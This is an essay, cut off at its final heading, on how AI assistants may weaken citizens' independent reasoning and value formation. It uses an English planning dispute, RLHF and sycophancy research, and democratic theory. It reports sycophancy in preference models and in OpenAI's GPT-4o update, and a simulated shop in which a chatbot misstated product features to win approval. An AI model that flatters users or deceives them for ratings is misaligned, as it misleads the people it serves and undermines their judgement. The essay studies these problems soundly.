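# Protecting independent human reasoning and value formation in democracies that use AI

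## What independent deliberation needs and where AI enters

Democracies take their direction from citizens' opinions, and in most accounts of democracy, citizens should reason about those opinions together before anyone counts them. In this process, called democratic deliberation, citizens or their representatives give one another reasons before they make a collective decision. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the idea that good decisions emerge from public debate as well as from adding up preferences. People now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions and write text on request, to study, draft letters and make up their minds on public questions. These assistants can help people take part in public debate when jargon and paperwork used to keep them out. They can also do so much of the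 work that people reason less for themselves, or take on values they would not call their own on reflection.

### A planning dispute

A resident of an English town might hear that a developer wants to clear a wood and build houses, and that the council is inviting comments. The resident might then ask an AI assistant to explain the dispute, say which side is right and draft a comment.

Requests like this are already common enough to trouble planners. The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, wrote *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* after councils reported growing numbers of AI-written comments, some far too long and some citing policies or case law that do not exist. A service called Objector offers "policy-backed objections in minutes" for £45, according to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism*. One AI-driven campaign produced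 at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester, as Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide*.

Councils also use AI to process the comments they receive. *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a post by MHCLG Digital, the housing ministry's digital team, describes a tool in Greater Cambridge that summarises comments on the local plan as people submit them and lets respondents amend the summary. Greenwich tried a similar tool on 3,000 comments from 600 respondents. Its principal planning officer, Catherine McRory, says in MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) that the tool was a powerful support but no replacement for officers' expertise.

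*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example, a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could leave this person believing that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland. It could push them, without their noticing, to rank economic need above the environment, or the reverse. Or it could draft a comment that misstates their position. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic or their actions are out of line with their values.

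That definition covers one person in one situation. Deliberation goes on for years and among many people, so abilities and group effects matter too. In the planning case, AI can affect what the resident can work out unaided, what the resident comes to value, and the variety of views that reach the council.

What people can work out unaided depends on their cognitive resources, meaning the attention, knowledge, skill and persistence they can bring to a question without AI. A good explanation adds to these. The resident might learn that traffic counts as a ground for objection and that falling house prices do not. If the assistant writes the whole comment, the resident may learn much less. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, argues that composing a text is one of the ways people come to know its subject, and worries about a culture in which an essay or a report no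 longer implies that its author understands it. Such understanding is organic understanding, which people build through their own effort, experience and exchange with others, for example by walking through the wood or arguing with a neighbour who needs a house. It need not be more accurate than the assistant's summary, but the resident can build on it, answer a councillor's question and notice when the developer changes the plans.

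According to Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill does harm when the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately or to judging and acting by one's values. They see no disempowerment in people losing the ability to navigate by the stars when they have satellite navigation. Weighing up a public dispute, however, seems to be a skill whose loss would do harm.

Value formation is the process by which people come to hold, test and revise their views of what matters. "Which side is right?" is partly a question about values. The resident can check how many homes the scheme provides and which species live in the wood, but no survey can settle how much woodland a new home is worth. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering its user, even if it is well intended. Many people who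 took their values from a church or a trade union would dispute that. A weaker claim, which is easier to accept, is that someone who receives a verdict before facing the trade-off has had less chance to work out what they think.

Variety of views has to be judged across all the comments together. If a thousand residents put the same question to the same assistant, they may all send in the same few arguments, and the council may never hear about the footpath that floods every winter. Researchers call this homogenisation, a loss of variety in what people, or the AI systems they use, write and think. It can happen even when every resident is pleased with the help. A planning officer with 1,588 objections does not yet know how many different reasons they contain. But AI can also add views by helping people comment who would otherwise have stayed silent. Deliberation often favours people who already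 know the right vocabulary, as Sharoff argues in a chapter that Pournaras and colleagues summarise, and AI could help others turn everyday experience into arguments. The Local Government Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, told Peters much the same about complaints.

### Two senses of AI optimisation

Engineers use "optimisation" to mean adjusting a system's outputs towards a measurable target, such as user approval or engagement. In politics, the word can mean treating public choices as problems for which a machine should compute the best answer. A council would be optimising in this sense if it asked an AI system to score every possible building site and then built on the highest-scoring one.

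Pournaras and colleagues object that there is no established science for choosing what goal to optimise a society for, and that a one-dimensional goal is a gross oversimplification. In the case of the wood, the system would need an exchange rate to add homes gained to habitat lost, and the residents disagree about that rate. They can still use a computer to work out how many homes each option would add and how much habitat would be lost. Optimisation in the engineering sense affects the resident less visibly, because it has shaped the assistant before the conversation starts.

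### How an assistant learns from approval

The standard recipe has four steps.

1. The developer trains a large language model on a vast body of text. The model learns to predict what comes next and picks up facts, grammar and styles of argument on the way.
2. The developer tunes the model on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as ideal responses that people or existing models have written.
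3. People compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. From these choices the developer trains a preference model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer and gives each answer a score.
4. The assistant writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

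Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics of the last two steps. In the usual preference model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training then aims for high scores while a penalty keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(β × score) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A larger β gives high scores more weight relative to the penalty.

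Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resident has a fact wrong and the untuned model would agree with the mistake 40% of the time. If the preference model scores agreement one point above correction, training with β = 1 raises that share to about 64%, and β = 2 raises it to 83%. If correction scores one point higher instead, β = 1 lowers the share to about 20%. Training can therefore make the assistant more or less truthful, depending on which answer scores higher.

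The fault in the first case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues measured how often preference models have the bias toward agreement that produces it. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available preference models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

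In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the new version. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

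Whether people reward models for flattery depends a good deal on who rates the answers and under what instructions. Agreement is sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to three sets of human ratings. In all three, raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral claims, the results differed by source. Voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries leaned slightly against it.

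Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other pressures towards agreement. AI judges now do some of the rating, and when an AI model wrote a scoring guide for "supportiveness", the guide rewarded answers that validate the user's views. Across 20 values chosen as likely to cause trouble, training a small model with such guides raised inappropriate agreement by about three points compared with guides for the opposite values. Placing a short description of the user just before the question had a larger effect. It raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by seven points on average, though the increase was only 0.3 points in one model and 21.4 in another. The study used synthetic users and test questions, so the figures show how sensitive models are to these influences, not how often they agree inappropriately in everyday use. Still, a resident whose assistant has stored the fact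 that they are a keen birdwatcher has some reason to wonder whether its verdict on the wood is skewed towards their views.

### Approval now, competence later

An answer can please raters by being complete as well as by agreeing with them. Raters usually judge an answer moments after reading it, when a complete answer looks better than a half-finished one. If a rater compared two replies to the resident's request, a polished comment ready to send would probably beat a set of questions about what the resident has seen in the wood and cares about. The rating doesn't measure whether the resident could defend the comment at a public meeting two weeks later.

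Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a problem of credit assignment. The long-term benefits people care about arrive late and are hard to trace to one conversation, so training relies on approval, which is a more plentiful signal. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, contrast assistants, which rarely decline to help, with a good mentor, who knows when not to. Such a mentor offers scaffolding in the form of hints and questions that leave the learner to do the reasoning.

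*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop to show that a chatbot can win more approval while leaving its users worse off. The chatbot could see the features of three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. A purchase that met the shopper's requirement earned a positive score, which was higher if the price was low. A purchase that didn't meet it earned −1, and buying nothing earned 0. When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the chat, satisfaction rose while the shoppers' score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When raters first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and the score rose together. A language model played the shoppers in training, but a study with human participants also favoured the delayed ratings. Extending this result from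 purchases to a citizen's competence is a further inference, although people rating a draft comment also can't see its later effect on their competence.

Developers know about these incentives. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a statement of principles, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that helpfulness does not mean "pleasing the user" and asks the model to weigh a person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It also concedes that training may fall short of this. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four with two members at Anthropic, tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, choosing the answers the model scored highest did not much change how often this happened. Users, however, tend to rate conversations of this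 kind above average.

Sometimes an AI should give a complete answer. A resident with two jobs and a deadline tonight, for example, may reasonably want a draft without a lesson. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the AI acts as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. Users could also overrule the coach.

### What independence can mean

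People have always relied on teachers, newspapers and parties to form political opinions, so a standard of independence that condemns all such reliance is useless. Deferring to others is not in itself a loss. Sharma and colleagues point to children who follow their parents' guidance and patients who rely on doctors. Doctors control access to medicines and shape what patients understand about their illness. This creates a risk, which the profession addresses through ethical training and a principle of patient autonomy. The useful question is what conditions make reliance on an AI assistant acceptable, and there are at least three ways to answer it.

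The strictest reading of independence is *no AI influence*. The resident reads the documents, talks to neighbours and writes the comment alone. This gives researchers a clean comparison group, but it is too demanding as a rule for citizens, because the neighbours may have used an assistant and the council may use one to summarise the comment. It would also silence some of the people whom AI helps to speak.

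A looser reading is *no hidden or steered influence*. An assistant may inform and even persuade, provided the resident can see that it is doing so and nobody has steered it towards an end the resident has not accepted. A developer who paid for favourable answers would plainly break this condition. Sycophancy is a harder case because the resident cannot see the bias, but nobody need have intended it. Labels help only partly. The footer PAS wants on AI-drafted comments would let the council know that AI assisted, but it would not show the resident what shaped the advice.

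The remaining reading is *a retained ability to check and reject*. Influence from any source is acceptable under this reading as long as the resident could look up the policy the draft cites, discover that it does not exist, and discard the draft. PAS's guidelines come close to this with their request that platforms prompt users to remove anything they do not understand. This reading separates cognitive offloading, in which people hand a defined mental task to a tool and keep control of the reasoning, from cognitive surrender, in which they adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. It also fits the idea of epistemic agency, a person's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. Its weakness is that people may not use the ability they retain. A resident who could check every citation but never does is independent only in theory, and the ability may fade without practice.

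Which reading should govern depends partly on whether people's beliefs and values need to be their own, which philosophers dispute, and partly on facts. Mathematical models can show what would happen to a population that relied on a shared source, given certain assumptions about how people learn. Randomised experiments can show that AI help caused a change in someone's unaided performance, moral judgement or vote intention, usually over a short period. Usage records and surveys cover ordinary life on a large scale but seldom establish causes. Comparisons of texts can detect a loss of variety, but people who use the same phrases may still disagree about a great deal.

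## Arguments about whether beliefs and values must be one's own

The best-known argument for making up one's own mind is older than computers, and it begins with a concession. Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, accepts that young people should learn what earlier generations found out, and that custom is "presumptive evidence" of what has worked. But those generations may have had too narrow an experience or misread it, and what suited them may not suit someone else. Mill's main argument covers the harder case, a custom that is both good and suitable:

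1. People exercise judgement and moral preference only when they make a choice.
2. These faculties, like muscles, improve only with use.
3. Someone who does or believes a thing merely because others do makes no choice.
4. So that person's faculties do not improve, even if the act is right and the belief true.

Mill also argues that what people are like matters, as well as what they do. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. He also wants people's desires to be their own, meaning that they express a person's nature as that person has cultivated it. Desires can be a person's own in this sense even if they have outside influences.

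A reader can doubt the claim about worth and still accept the claim about practice, which experiments can test. When the argument is applied to AI, its weak point is the third premise. A resident who asks an assistant about the wood still makes choices, such as what to ask and whether to believe the answer. How much judgement the resident exercises depends on how they use the assistant.

Vallier's *On the Noble Uses of AI* draws on Mill to defend cognitive offloading. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill ranks the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling above those of mere sensation, so a tool that removes drudgery can free people for better things. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic, and mathematicians went on to solve harder problems. Vallier defends offloading only if people keep the ability to evaluate, choose and reason through hard cases. He compares two patients with the same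 diagnosis. One asks an AI which treatment to have and follows its answer, with no way to catch a mistake. The other reads the research that the AI finds and takes a list of questions to her doctor. She may get slower at reading dense medical papers, but she gets better at weighing trade-offs. As a warning, Vallier cites Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. He blames the crash on flying skills that had faded from disuse.

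Vallier would give mechanical work to AI and leave deliberation to people, but it can be hard to tell in advance which tasks are mechanical. Searching a planning file looks mechanical, for example, but a resident doing it might notice that the developer counted bats in January, when they hibernate, and question the count.

### Dependence on experts and on tools

Nobody can check most of what they believe. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. Hardwig starts from the premises that a layperson can have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, and that the layperson often cannot obtain or assess the expert's evidence. He concludes that deferring is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself.

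Mill could accept much of this, since he treats other people's experience as evidence. But Hardwig's argument requires a reason to trust the expert. A patient can point to a doctor's qualifications and to colleagues who would object to bad advice. Users of an AI assistant can point to test results and past experience, but they have reason to give its agreement less weight because assistants can be sycophantic. Hardwig's argument also works better for facts than for values. For example, an ecologist's expertise on bats doesn't extend to how much woodland a new home is worth.

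The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh focuses on the believer's epistemic agency rather than the source of a belief. He argues that democracy needs citizens who can form and revise their political beliefs, and that AI puts democracy at risk because it can reduce their control over this process. It can do so in at least three ways: someone may use it to manipulate citizens, it may change the type of knowledge available to them, and it may keep them in epistemic bubbles, where they rarely encounter opposing sources. Only the first of these requires anyone to intend the effect. Coeckelbergh (2025) extends the concern to language models, whose fluent errors add to the problem.

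People cannot control their beliefs at will. A resident cannot, for example, simply decide to believe that the wood has no bats. But people do control their inquiries. They can choose what to look up, whom to ask, and when to reopen a question they thought they had settled. They keep this control when they are given a single confident summary, but they have less occasion to use it.

A more radical reply denies that the assistant is an outside influence. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in his notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. If the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they argue, the address in it is one of his beliefs even before he looks it up. They note that Otto always has the notebook with him, can find the information easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote it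 down because he had once accepted it. They were unsure whether the last feature was necessary for the address to count as a belief.

That feature makes a large difference for an AI assistant. Some people already have an assistant always available and automatically trust its answers, but doing so without ever having examined them is close to the definition of cognitive surrender. Otto filled his notebook himself, whereas a company trains the assistant and can change its behaviour overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

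Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) treats present fears about AI as a new version of Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. It cites evidence that human Go players made more novel moves after programs surpassed them. Clark also thinks people will need new skills in judging when to trust these systems. The Go evidence is encouraging, but Go players can find out which of a program's ideas work by seeing who wins, while someone choosing between preserving woodland and building homes has no such test.

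### Ready-made values

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes how people can lose their values without anyone deceiving them. Value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or numerical, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

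One of Nguyen's cases is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Suppose an applicant's values are real but unfinished, in that she wants to do something for immigrants but has not worked out what. Before the rankings, she would have read about the schools' missions, visited some and talked to people. One school might have favoured academic research, another corporate practice and another work with poor communities nearby. Comparing them would have pushed her to ask what she wanted from a legal career.

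The ranking puts all the schools in one order. It gives the most weight to incoming students' grades and admission-test scores and to graduates' employment rate, and none to service to poor communities. She can use the ranking without being captured by it. She might reason that a prestigious school would give her more influence over immigration law, and then weigh that influence against a less prestigious school's better training for activists. She is captured when her goal becomes attending the highest-ranked school that will admit her. She may still say that she cares about immigrants but judge every actual choice by rank, which Nguyen calls application capture.

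Espeland and Sauder found that most prospective students seemed to care about the ranking directly, not only because employers look at it. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, and most eventually gave the mission up. Their administrators may have kept their own values and only responded to the incentives, but the next applicants still have fewer kinds of school to choose from.

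Nguyen's account of what the applicant loses has the following steps:

1. People live better by values that they have fitted to their own character and circumstances.
2. They achieve this fit by living under a value for a while, noticing whether they feel absorbed or listless, and adjusting it.
3. Large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so individuals cannot adjust them.
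4. Someone who adopts such a measure unmodified therefore gives up the fit, even if they chose it freely and knew what they were doing.

The applicant cannot ask the magazine to count immigration clinics. Nguyen allows that the clarity and motivation that come with capture may sometimes outweigh what is lost. His argument no longer rests on autonomy, as it did in an earlier version of the paper. He reports that the earlier argument failed against objections from philosophers who stress how much even autonomous people owe to others.

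Taking part in setting a measure does not fully solve the problem. Nguyen describes a slightly fictionalised campaign in which humanities staff at his university agreed to demand 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour, both of which they could track for years. He also wanted creative work and a variety of intellectual interests, but nobody had a measure for them. He calls this value swamping. A democracy that gathers millions of opinions faces this risk whether or not it uses AI.

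An AI assistant differs from a ranking because it answers in words and can adapt to the person. It might ask the applicant what she hopes to do and help her refine the answer, which is the reverse of capture. Nguyen's argument applies more directly to the scores used to develop AI systems. A developer who sets out to help people and ends up pursuing thumbs-up ratings has replaced a richer aim with a simple measure. White's *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* examines a related case, recommender systems that hold people's attention, build profiles from their data and use those profiles to choose what to show them. Nguyen also uses the idea of the extended mind to warn that if a device with a built-in standard of success becomes part of someone's mind, that person has taken in a value system somebody else created.

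Nguyen acknowledges that all values have social sources. A friend taught him to hear what was good in jazz, and he then developed tastes of his own. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) helps explain why some influences are still suspect. Elster starts from the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People form such adaptive preferences when their wants shrink, without their noticing, to fit what is available. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. Both processes can produce the same preference and equal satisfaction, so what people want and how satisfied they are cannot show how their preferences formed. This is a problem for any developer who relies on user ratings, because ratings will rise if people come to want the kind of answer that assistants usually give.

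### Government that citizens cannot follow

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Jürgen Habermas argues that people maintain shared meanings, loyalties and a sense of who they are by talking to one another, and in particular by making claims that others can question. Markets and administrations coordinate people through money and power, which work whether or not anyone is convinced. Habermas thinks a complex society needs these too, but that they cannot produce understanding. Schooling, family life and public debate depend on understanding, so they are damaged when money and power take them over. Habermas called this the colonisation of the lifeworld.

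He was not writing about AI, but the English planning system may now be an example. A resident's assistant can write an objection, the council's software can summarise it, and the objection can count even though no person has given a reason to another. Money and power have always had a place in village meetings too, so it would be unfair to compare this process with an ideal one.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies a related standard to government. An algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people deal with one another and with the information behind decisions. Danaher's argument has two premises:

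1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimate procedures.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts goods wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they cannot find anything until the algorithm plots them a route. He thinks this kind of general understanding is not enough when the state coerces people. In his view, citizens must be able to examine the factors that produce a decision, though not every line of code. Trade secrets, machine-learned rules and layers of interacting software make those factors difficult to examine.

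Danaher does not want to scrap these systems, which can help a short-staffed tax office find evaders and might reduce officials' bias, although they can also reproduce it. He looks for ways to keep people involved, but finds problems with each. If human experts review the algorithms, citizens must defer to the experts. If everyone has a private AI assistant to explain official decisions, citizens must rely on whoever built it. He also notes that in the human–computer chess teams of the time, top-ranked players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often.

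Private assistants of this kind now exist, and they weaken Danaher's second premise. A resident can ask one to explain a planning decision in plain language and then ask it follow-up questions for an hour. This helps if the decision had reasons that a person can follow and the assistant reports them correctly. Danaher also considers whether the extended mind thesis would make the assistant's understanding count as the citizen's. He replies that the thesis is too controversial to rely on, and that legitimate participation needs conscious understanding. Using a calculator, for example, doesn't give someone that understanding of the steps it performs.

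*The Root of Algocratic Illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. If opacity wrongs people by denying them an effective appeal, for instance, a working appeal system might remedy that even if the algorithm stayed hard to understand.

In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota describes how the Netherlands used automated systems to monitor welfare benefits with little human intervention. More than 20,000 families faced false accusations of fraud, and the affair contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Sorota argues that clear explanations are not enough, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", and calls for a clear path to recourse.

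### Institutions that no longer need people

Every argument so far assumes that what citizens think makes some difference to what institutions do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question whether that would last. In outline, they argue:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
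2. AI could replace much of that work and cooperation.
3. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to correct them.
4. Trouble in one system would spread, because a firm that gains wealth by replacing workers can spend it on shaping laws and opinions.
5. People could therefore lose their influence for good, even if no AI system ever set out to seize power.

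Their historical evidence is that states that depended on taxpayers, motivated soldiers and educated workers had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The analogy is only suggestive. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenue, though it was already a democracy when it discovered oil.

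Kulveit and colleagues reach their conclusion without claiming that anyone's opinions are inauthentic. A council could receive a thousand thoughtful comments, each written without AI, and have little reason to act on them. Their argument about culture, however, does concern how people form values. Ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, which limited how much harm an idea could do before the communities that held it failed. If AI systems increasingly create, select and pass on ideas, that limit weakens. They also acknowledge that culture shapes what people want. If AI changes those wants, satisfying them does not necessarily serve people well, which is Elster's problem on a larger scale.

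Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this sort attribute nearly everything that happens to technology. In his reading, they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it, and they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

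Jedlička is right that organised resistance could change the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but expect firms and states to use their growing power against such efforts. The two papers differ on how strong the resistance would be, and neither measures it. The first premise, that institutions listen partly because they need people, does not depend on the forecast. If it is true, protecting citizens' reasoning will not by itself keep those institutions responsive.

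### The charge of paternalism

Some people will want an assistant that flatters them or thinks for them. Anyone who proposes to protect them from it seems to claim to know better than they do how they should think. Mill is hard to cite in support of such protection, because he also opposes letting a government prescribe opinions or decide which arguments people may hear. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that controls culture to shield citizens from AI gains power over how they understand the world, and may become less accountable to them.

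The objection has less force against some measures than others. Mill's principle applies only to people who have reached "the maturity of [their] faculties", so it does not rule out schools asking pupils to write without help. A rule against secretly steering users restricts developers and leaves users free to ask for whatever they like. Doing nothing is not neutral, because companies already decide how assistants behave.

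A further defence appeals to the effects on other people. An editor's note to one edition of Mill makes the general point that seemingly private habits can harm the public, as when nightly drunkenness burdens a health system. Likewise, a citizen who stops thinking about politics still votes on matters that affect everyone else. But this defence would also seem to support competence tests for voters. It makes a better case for offering people resources such as good teaching, independent sources of information and a coaching mode they can switch off. Nguyen's argument also leaves adults free to accept the downsides of value capture once they know about them.

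### Judging the process instead of the origin

Mill, Nguyen and Elster all allow for values that came from someone else. Independence might then depend on how people come to hold a belief or value. It seems reasonable to require that they are aware of what influences them, can contest it, and can draw on several sources. Vallier similarly proposes that people be able to challenge an AI's answer, understand how it arose, and leave when they need to.

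These conditions cover much of what troubles Coeckelbergh. Secret manipulation violates the first, and an epistemic bubble violates the third. Sycophancy is harder to detect, even for a resident who consults a second assistant. If the second assistant's developer trained it on similar ratings, the two may share a bias and be a poor check on each other.

The law-school applicant, however, can meet all three conditions. She knows that a magazine made the ranking, she can read its critics, and she is free to visit the schools. She may still let the ranking settle everything, like the resident who never checks a citation. The opportunity to judge for herself is not enough for Mill, whose argument concerns the use of judgement, or for Nguyen, whose argument concerns the work of fitting values to a life.

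So the worry still holds even if beliefs and values don't need pure origins, but it needs a fourth condition, which is that people must sometimes do the reasoning themselves. How often they must do so is partly an empirical question, like how many hours a pilot must fly by hand to stay competent, and they need not do so on every subject. Nguyen suggests a "value federalism", in which large groups settle some values together and leave others to communities or individuals. A shared target may make sense for vaccination, while a shared standard for music would offer much less benefit. Good conditions for each person also don't guarantee variety among people, since careful people may all consult the same few sources.

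### Deciding and advising

The arguments against letting AI decide public questions differ from the arguments against taking its advice. Danaher and Sorota base their arguments on authority, holding that people subject to a coercive decision should be able to understand it, take part in it and seek redress. This would hold even if the AI were more accurate than any council and citizens' own reasoning were unimpaired. *AI Has a Democracy Problem* adds that people form preferences while governing, so a system that only collects preferences and computes the result omits part of what democracies do.

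The concerns of Mill, Coeckelbergh and Nguyen apply to AI advice even if a human makes every final decision. Suppose that all the voters in a town follow the same AI assistant's recommendation. They have kept their authority, since they could have voted otherwise, but they may have exercised very little judgement. If voters in another town reason carefully without AI and a council algorithm ignores them, their judgement is sound but they have no authority. Appeals and human review would help the second town but do little for the first, where voters need to practise judgement and hear from different sources.

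A system that advises officials can also gradually come to make their decisions. Danaher distinguishes systems that act only on a human's command, systems that act under human oversight, and systems that act with no human involved. Officials who are formally allowed to overrule a system can still lose the habit of doing so. Sorota describes how a recommendation becomes the default and then the rule, until the clerk seldom overrides it, partly because the institution discourages overriding and partly because the clerk has forgotten how. Records of how often officials overrule a system, and of what happens to them when they do, are therefore better evidence of who decides than job descriptions are.

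Much of the AI now proposed for public participation would only assist the people taking part. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) describes a French-based project to use language models to translate, summarise, moderate and help people formulate their views. He criticises other work in the field as an "engineers' democracy" that offers better surveys instead of tools for deliberation. If a council used AI only to tally opinions on building houses in a wood, its councillors would still make the decision, but a birdwatcher and a neighbour who needs a house might never hear each other's reasons.

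## Mathematical models of shared reliance on AI

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical defence of counting opinions without discussion. His jury theorem applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose that all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that they are right or wrong independently. A larger group is then more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. The votes behave like tosses of a weighted coin, whose favoured side almost always comes up more often given enough tosses.

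Suppose 1,001 residents vote on whether a drainage scheme would stop a footpath from flooding, and each has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. On average, about 551 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer vote correctly, which is more than three standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

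Now suppose that 200 residents stop judging for themselves and copy one AI, which is right 80% of the time. Each copier becomes more accurate, and the average resident's accuracy rises to 60%. But the copiers all vote the same way. When the AI is wrong, the other 801 residents must cast 501 correct votes for the majority to be right, but on average they cast about 441. Their chance of reaching 501 is roughly 1 in 100,000, so the town is right only when the AI is, or about 80% of the time.

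| Residents who copy the AI | Average resident's accuracy | Majority right when the AI is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 56% | 93% | 98.6% |
| 91 | 57% | 50% | 90% |
| 150 | 59% | 1% | 80% |
| 200 | 60% | 0.001% | 80% |

With 91 copiers, the majority has an even chance of being right when the AI is wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* gives the general rule for voters who may follow an opinion leader. The majority in a large group approaches certainty of being right only if each voter's chance of following is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the voters' own accuracy. The limit is 9.1% for p = 0.55 and 33% for p = 0.75, so a better-informed town can withstand much more copying.

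This rule also applies to opinion leaders other than AI, such as newspapers, and mathematicians studied opinion leaders in the 1980s. The dependence between votes can be hard to detect. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that if the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the chance that a voter copies the leader. When that chance is at the 9.1% limit, the correlation is only about 0.008.

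Copying an AI can also help, if the AI is right more often than a majority of people judging independently. If 11 committee members are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right 63% of the time, so the committee would do better to copy an AI that is more accurate than that. If 1,001 town residents are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right about 74% of the time, and the town would do better to copy an AI that exceeds that figure.

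The 99.9% figure is also too optimistic a baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another, but that voters still share evidence, concepts and distractions. Even without AI, residents who all relied on the same misleading flood map would tend to be wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann think it is wrong in almost all real applications to conclude that huge groups are infallible. They still expect larger groups to do better than smaller ones, and they think deliberation can make people more competent by giving them more evidence. A resident who repeats an AI's verdict gives the neighbours much less evidence than one who has walked the footpath.

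The theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. There is such an answer to whether the scheme would stop the flooding, but there may not be one to how much woodland a new home is worth, in which case voters' answers cannot be more or less accurate. Some political questions are hard to classify. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that asking British voters whether they preferred to stay in the European Union would have elicited a preference, while asking whether membership was better for the country would have invited a factual judgement. The 2016 referendum asked whether the country "should" remain, which philosophers can read either way.

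### Asking more than one AI

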